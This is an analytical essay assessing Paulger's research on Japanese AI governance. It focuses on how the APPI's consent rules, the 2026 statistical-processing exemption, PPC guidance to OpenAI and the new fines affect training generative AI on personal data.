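Paulger worries that governments in the region will each write their own AI rules with little regard for the others. Companies would then face higher costs and more complicated compliance, which could discourage investment and slow the spread of useful technology. Some countries would also protect people's personal data better than others. He recommends that governments align their rules with international frameworks, including the Hiroshima one, and agree on definitions of terms such as "foundation model".

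His evidence is a comparison of official recommendations in the five countries he studied. All five governments recommend that organisations have internal AI policies and be transparent. At least four also recommend impact assessments, data quality controls, privacy programmes, security testing and labels for AI-generated content. Paulger finds that many of these measures "overlap significantly" with the wider Hiroshima framework, which includes the code.

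The overlap is useful because a company that tests its models and documents the results for one country can reuse much of that work in another. However, it is weaker evidence of independent agreement than it looks, since Japan led the Hiroshima process and then wrote its guidelines to match. Japan is also the only one of the five that belongs to the G7. Common measures also do not remove differences in legal force or purpose. China's rules are binding, and Paulger describes them as meant to align AI services with national interests, so a company could follow the Hiroshima code in full and still break Chinese law.

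Paulger also warns of fragmentation within countries, where several laws and guidelines may apply to the same system. Japan reduced this problem in 2024 by merging three sets of guidelines. Since then it has added the Article 13 guideline, and version 1.2 refers to separate documents on government procurement, AI in local government and technical security. Each has its own purpose, but a firm that sells a chatbot to a city hospital may need to read most of them.

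### Paulger's forecast about the AI Basic Plan

In mid-2025 Paulger wrote that the national AI plan required by the Act had "the potential to introduce a wide range of possible initiatives". The cabinet adopted the first plan on 23 December 2025, and the second followed in July 2026.

The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) says that the first plan aimed to restart the economy with "Trustworthy AI", and that 180,000 government employees are using AI through a government system called GENAI. The second plan turns to AI agents, physical AI and models for particular industries. It calls for more data centres, less dependence on any one country or company, and a new council of industry, academia and government. Its four policy areas are AI use, AI development, governance, and changes to work and society.

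Paulger was therefore right about the range of initiatives, though a forecast of "possible initiatives" was almost certain to prove right. His suggestion that the plan might add to companies' burden is harder to confirm, because many of the measures are tasks for the government and the strictest duties now in prospect come from the planned amendment to the Act. The second plan pointed toward that amendment. It committed the government to reviewing systems "including those under the AI Act" and warned that AI agents make it unclear who is responsible.

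The Cabinet Office attributes the quick revision to the rapid development of AI agents and describes its method as a "perpetual beta", which is agile governance in practice. It also admits that by 2025 Japan had fallen further behind other growing countries in AI use and private investment. The Act was too new to have changed much by then, but the economic benefit that was the main justification for its light rules has yet to appear.

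### How many companies follow the guidelines?

The ministries asked businesses how much they used the business guidelines and drew on the answers when preparing version 1.2. No known survey figure shows what share of Japanese companies follow the guidelines.

Most of the other available evidence comes from large companies. The appendix describes how NEC, Toshiba, Fujitsu, SoftBank and NTT Data manage AI, and version 1.2 added IBM and Amazon Web Services. These companies have specialist staff and a reason to publicise good practice, so their examples are weak evidence of how a small manufacturer or a local clinic manages AI.

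The ministries seem to know that smaller organisations struggle. The communications ministry's December 2025 agenda included the difficulties businesses have in using the guidelines. By March 2026, METI was preparing a short guide for beginners, and the communications ministry was developing a chatbot to help readers find the relevant passages. Both should make the guidelines easier to use. To learn whether more companies follow them, the ministries would need to repeat their survey and ask about specific steps, such as whether a company keeps the records its role calls for.

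## Deciding whether personal data may be used to train a model

Unlike the AI Promotion Act, the APPI has penalties. Paulger counts data protection law among the main sources of binding rules for generative AI because it applies to any processing of personal data, regulators already exist to enforce it, and developers commonly train models on such data. Under Article 171, the APPI also covers foreign companies that handle data about people in Japan to supply goods or services there.

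### Purpose and consent under the APPI

Paulger starts by asking what legal authority a developer has to process personal data. That question suits the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires a legal ground for all processing. In Japan a business can generally collect and use ordinary personal information without consent if it specifies its purpose and makes that purpose known, as A&O Shearman's *Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information promulgated* (2026) explains. Consent is necessary only for certain acts. The main rules, in the English text on Japanese Law Translation, are these:

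- **Article 17:** a business must specify its "purpose of use" as far as possible, and can later change it only to something appreciably linked to the original.
- **Article 18(1):** it needs consent to use personal information beyond what that purpose requires.
- **Article 20(2):** it needs consent to acquire sensitive personal information, such as a medical history.
- **Article 21:** it must notify people of the purpose or publish it.
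- **Article 27(1):** it needs consent to give personal data, meaning information in a searchable database, to a third party.

Each consent rule has exceptions. Paulger cites Article 18(2) for the general rule on using personal information beyond its specified purpose, but that paragraph covers information acquired through a merger or similar event. This error doesn't change his conclusions.

Paulger applies these rules to developers that crawl the web, collect what users type into their services, or reuse data they already hold.

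### Data crawled from the web

Developers who crawl the web can rarely ask for consent, because they can't identify or contact the people whose personal data they collect. Paulger therefore looks for exceptions to consent, and concludes that developers would have "little difficulty" using public data in Japan because the law appears to require only that the data is publicly available.

Paulger is broadly right about ordinary personal information, though for a different reason. A developer needs no exception for public data because it doesn't need consent to collect ordinary personal information, whether public or not. It must specify and publish its purpose, and it must not obtain the information by deception or use it in a way that could encourage unlawful acts.

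Paulger is too optimistic about sensitive information. The exception in Article 20(2)(vii) depends on who made the information public. It covers information made public by the person concerned, government bodies, academic research institutions, the groups listed in Article 57 (news organisations, for example) and others named in PPC rules. A developer can collect a woman's blog post about her own diabetes, but the exception does not apply if a neighbour reveals her illness on a public forum. Paulger's own table for Japan gives this limit correctly, so the phrase "little difficulty" in his main text is hard to defend.

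He also illustrates the problem with a case from 2022, in which a Californian artist found photographs from her private medical records in a dataset scraped from the internet, which developers had used to train image generators. A developer subject to the APPI could have relied on the exception only if the artist herself or one of the listed bodies had put the photographs online, which a crawler usually can't determine.

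A company that compiles personal data into a searchable database and sells it to a developer generally needs consent, even if every entry came from an open website, because Article 27(1) has no exception for public information. For some data, the company can instead let people opt out and notify the PPC, but this option doesn't cover sensitive information.

Paulger rightly doubts that the academic research exception is much use for purely commercial models. A company may acquire sensitive information from a university without consent if the two do research together, at least part of the purpose is academic, and there is no risk of unjustly infringing anyone's rights. The university has to supply the data, so the company can't crawl it alone and add an academic partner later.

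Practitioners found the law harder than Paulger suggested. Legal 500's *Proposed Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI)* lists the collection of publicly available sensitive data for training among the uncertainties that the 2026 reform appears at least partly intended to resolve.

### Prompts typed by users

Paulger expects fewer problems with consent when developers train on data from their own users, because they can reach those users. When a business obtains personal information directly from someone in writing, including electronically, Article 21(2) requires it to state the purpose beforehand. A chatbot company that wants to train on prompts should therefore say so before people start typing. Article 21 makes an exception where the purpose is obvious from the circumstances, but a user who asks for help with a letter may not expect the company to keep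 it as training data.

Sensitive information requires consent, and a user can't easily give it for someone else, as when a man describes his mother's dementia to a chatbot. The exception for public information probably doesn't cover private prompts. The research exception has the same limits here as for crawled data.

A second problem arises when an organisation enters other people's data. On 2 June 2023 the PPC published a general notice on generative AI, in *生成AIサービスの利用に関する注意喚起等について* (2023), with two checks for businesses:

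1. Before entering personal information in a prompt, make sure this is necessary for the purpose already specified.
2. Before entering personal data without consent, make sure the provider won't use it for machine learning or for anything else beyond answering the prompt. Otherwise the business may break the law.

Suppose a hospital employee pastes a patient's record into a chatbot to draft a referral letter. Writing the letter probably falls within the purpose for which the hospital holds the record. But if the chatbot company also trains its model on the record, it is using the data for its own purposes, and the hospital may have given personal data to a third party without consent. The APPI does not treat a contractor as a third party when the contractor handles data on a business's behalf and within the business's purpose. Lawyers were unsure how far this exception covered AI services,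 which Legal 500 names as the other uncertainty behind the reform.

The PPC gave public bodies similar advice and told them to enter only the minimum personal data necessary. It warned ordinary users that a service might reproduce their information, possibly inaccurately, and advised them to read the service's terms and privacy policy.

### Data a company already holds

By default, a company may train a model on personal data it already holds if the training falls within the purpose for which it collected the data. A travel agency that collected booking records to arrange trips would probably need new consent to train a general-purpose chatbot on them. It might not need new consent if it had said from the start that it would use the records to develop AI services.

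Paulger gives academic research as the exception. This exception lets the agency provide the records to a university that needs them for research, but not train its own commercial product on them.

Paulger's table for Japan omits a more useful option, pseudonymisation under Article 41. A company processes the data so that nobody can identify a person without combining it with other information, and the limit on changing the purpose then no longer applies. The agency could publish a new purpose and train on the pseudonymised bookings itself, but it could not try to re-identify customers or, in general, give the data to another company. Paulger does mention anonymisation, which he says takes data outside data protection law, but removing every means of identifying people may also remove details the model needs.

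### What the PPC told OpenAI

The PPC also addressed OpenAI directly, on 1 June 2023, and published a summary the next day. It told the company not to acquire sensitive information about users or anyone else without consent, unless an exception applied. When collecting data for machine learning, the PPC's summary states, OpenAI should:

1. take steps to keep sensitive information out of what it collects;
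2. reduce any that gets in as soon as possible after collection;
3. delete or de-identify whatever it still finds before turning the material into a training dataset;
4. comply with requests from the person concerned or the PPC not to collect sensitive information from particular sites or third parties, unless it has a legitimate reason to refuse.

OpenAI was not to handle sensitive information in prompts that users had chosen to keep out of training, unless it had a legitimate reason. It also had to notify people of its purposes, or publish them, in Japanese.

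Paulger's account of the notice goes further than the published summary in three places. He writes that OpenAI should create a way to delete people's sensitive data after using it to train a model. The PPC asked for deletion before training, and told OpenAI to honour requests about collection. The timing matters because it is hard to trace one person's data inside a trained model, as Paulger notes elsewhere. He also writes that OpenAI should let users opt out of training, but the summary deals with users who have already opted out. Finally, he groups the notice with decisions that "all emphasized" informed consent for training on personal data in prompts, although the PPC mentioned consent only for sensitive information.

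Paulger calls these "enforcement decisions", which is too strong a term for Japan. The PPC issued its notice to OpenAI under Article 147, which allows it to give guidance and advice. OpenAI would not have faced a penalty merely for disregarding the notice. Ochiai and Hirayama (2023) accurately call it guidance in their title, *The first administrative guidance to generative AI platform*.

However, the duties behind the guidance are binding. If a company breaks the consent rule for sensitive information, the PPC can use Article 148 to recommend that it stop. If the company refuses without good reason and serious harm to people's rights is imminent, the PPC can issue an order. In urgent cases where serious harm has already occurred, it can issue an order without first making a recommendation. Disobeying an order is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison or a fine of JPY 1 million for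 the person responsible, and a fine of up to JPY 100 million for the company. The PPC can also announce publicly that a company has disobeyed.

The PPC issued a notice about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in February 2025. According to MLex's *Japan users warned of DeepSeek's data practices by Japanese privacy regulator* (2025), the PPC told users that DeepSeek's privacy policy was available only in English and Chinese, and drew attention to where the company stored their data. Hiroshima University passed the warning on to its staff and students in its *Notice Concerning Generated AI such as DeepSeek, etc*. This time the PPC was informing the public, and neither account mentions a finding that DeepSeek had broken the law.

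### The consent exemption passed in 2026

The PPC began reviewing the APPI in November 2023 and stated in its reform policy of 9 January 2026 that it aimed to submit a bill early. Parliament passed the amendment on 10 July 2026, and the government promulgated it on 17 July as Act No. 56. The amendment does not single out generative AI, as the Miyake law firm points out in *個人情報保護法等改正法案と生成AI* (2026), but it affects how companies collect training data, fine-tune models and use outside contractors.

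The main change for developers is an exemption for what lawyers translate as "statistical processing" or "statistical creation", which means analysing a large amount of data to find trends or characteristics. The result must not be personal information, and the work must be unlikely to harm people's rights. A company doing this does not need the consent of the people concerned to collect publicly available sensitive information, whoever published it, or to receive personal data from another company.

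Baker McKenzie, writing before the bill passed, said that AI development qualifies for the exemption if it is comparable to statistical analysis. Legal 500 expects typical training to qualify. A language model learns patterns from millions of pages, which fits the definition fairly well. A system designed to produce a health profile of a named person would not fit, because its output is personal information. Commercial developers can use the exemption because it is not limited to academic research.

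Nakazaki, in *Japan's APPI amendment bill would open narrow lane for some AI uses*, calls the exemption "not a free pass". To use it, a company must publish its name and details of the processing, keep this information available and take security measures. It can't use the data for other purposes or pass it on. Where one company supplies data to another, they must state in a written agreement that they are relying on the exemption.

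Baker McKenzie's list of activities under the exemption does not include a company's internal reuse of data it collected, so the travel agency would still need to check its original purpose, get consent or pseudonymise the records.

### An invented example: one million pages

Suppose a developer crawls one million pages to train a language model, and 20,000 of them contain health information about identifiable people. In 10,000 of these, the information was published by the person concerned or by a body listed in Article 20(2)(vii). Third parties posted the other 10,000, which the exception in that article does not cover. Assume the remaining 980,000 pages contain no sensitive information.

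| Pages | Under the current rules | Once the exemption applies |
|---|---|---|
| 980,000 without health information | Specify and publish the purpose | No change |
| 10,000 with health information from the person or a listed body | No consent needed | No consent needed |
| 10,000 with health information from other people | Get consent or remove | No consent needed if the training qualifies and the developer meets the conditions |

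Under the current rules, a developer has to tell the two groups of 10,000 apart, which is hard. Software can look for medical terms, but it often can't determine whether "Keiko" posted about her own illness or someone else used her name. A cautious developer would delete all 20,000 pages, which are only 2 percent of the crawl but might be the most useful part for a medical chatbot.

A filter that found 90 percent of the health pages and missed equal numbers from the two groups would still leave 2,000 pages, including 1,000 that the developer had no right to collect without consent. The PPC seems to allow for this in its guidance to OpenAI, since it asked the company to keep looking for sensitive information after collection.

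Once the exemption is in force, the developer could keep all 20,000 pages for training, as long as it published the required details. It could not sell the pages to an advertising company or use them to assess named people for insurance.

### The case for the exemption and the privacy objections

Supporters can point out that developers have no practical way to ask millions of strangers for consent, and that a model that learns how people describe diabetes need not reveal who has it. The exemption also means developers don't have to guess who posted each page. Large companies could perhaps afford the lawyers and filters needed to comply with the old rule, but smaller ones might avoid useful data.

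However, who posted a page matters a great deal to the person it describes. The woman with diabetes chose to write about it on her blog, but she had no say in her neighbour's post. Under the exemption, a developer could treat the two pages alike.

According to Miyake's *個人情報保護法ニュース No.19* (2026), the debate in parliament centred on whether companies should be able to obtain and share sensitive information without consent, even medical histories with names and addresses attached. Miyake also reports that members discussed whether companies should have to delete sensitive information or protect it with privacy-enhancing technology, and whether AI training could lead to people being re-identified.

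The most serious objection is the risk of re-identification, because the exemption assumes that the processing does not produce personal information. Paulger explains that models sometimes memorise and repeat parts of their training data. If a chatbot can be made to reveal Keiko's diagnosis, it has kept information about her as well as general patterns. Removing names before training would reduce this risk with little harm to most models' performance, so it would be sensible for the PPC to require it.

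The exemption may also weaken people's control over their data after it is collected. Article 35 currently lets a person ask a business to delete data held in a searchable database if the business acquired it in breach of Article 20. If the exemption makes the acquisition lawful, the person could no longer request deletion on that ground. They could still argue that the business no longer needs the data or that its use is likely to harm their rights, but they would first have to discover that the business has it. People who have never heard of the business are unlikely to see a notice on its website.

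### The new fines and the rules still to come

The amendment also gives the PPC its first power to impose fines directly. A&O Shearman list five conditions, all of which must be met:

- The company committed one of the specified violations, which include misusing the new exemption, giving personal data to a third party without the required consent and acquiring information by deception.
- It received money or something else of value for the violation, or for stopping it.
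- It failed to take reasonable care.
- The harm to people's rights is significant.
- More than 1,000 people are affected.

The fine corresponds to what the company received. If the developer in the example sold health pages about 3,000 people to an advertiser for JPY 5 million, it might have to pay about that amount. If the pages were about 800 people, it would pay nothing under this scheme. Shimpo records in *個人情報保護法の制度的課題と令和 7 年改正に向けた考察* that business groups opposed introducing fines.

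Such a fine is a weak deterrent on its own, because a company loses only its gain if caught and keeps it otherwise. It also suits data sales better than AI training, because it is unclear whether subscription revenue from a model counts as payment for a violation committed while training it. A&O Shearman's list of violations includes neither poor security nor acquiring sensitive information without consent under Article 20(2), the rule at the centre of the OpenAI guidance.

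The PPC's stronger powers to issue orders may matter more to AI companies. Under the bill that Baker McKenzie describes, the PPC can issue an order without a prior recommendation when harm is imminent, and can require a company to inform the people affected and disclose its violation publicly. It can also require a supplier to stop providing services that help another company break the law.

Tougher criminal penalties begin on 17 January 2027. The exemption and the fines start on a date the government has yet to set, no later than 17 July 2028. Until then, the current consent rules apply to crawled data.

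Much depends on rules the PPC has not yet written. In August 2026 it said that a Cabinet Order would set how fines are calculated and that its own rules would specify the exemption's conditions and what companies must disclose, according to MLex's *Japan's PPC outlines plans for implementing amended privacy law* (2026). It planned to consult groups representing individuals and businesses and to publish drafts for comment in January or February 2027. Committees in both houses of parliament attached 14-point resolutions to the bill, which Miyake expect to strongly influence the rules. A developer planning a crawl for 2028 can start recording where its data comes from, but it can't yet know whether it will have to remove names or test its model for memorised personal information.
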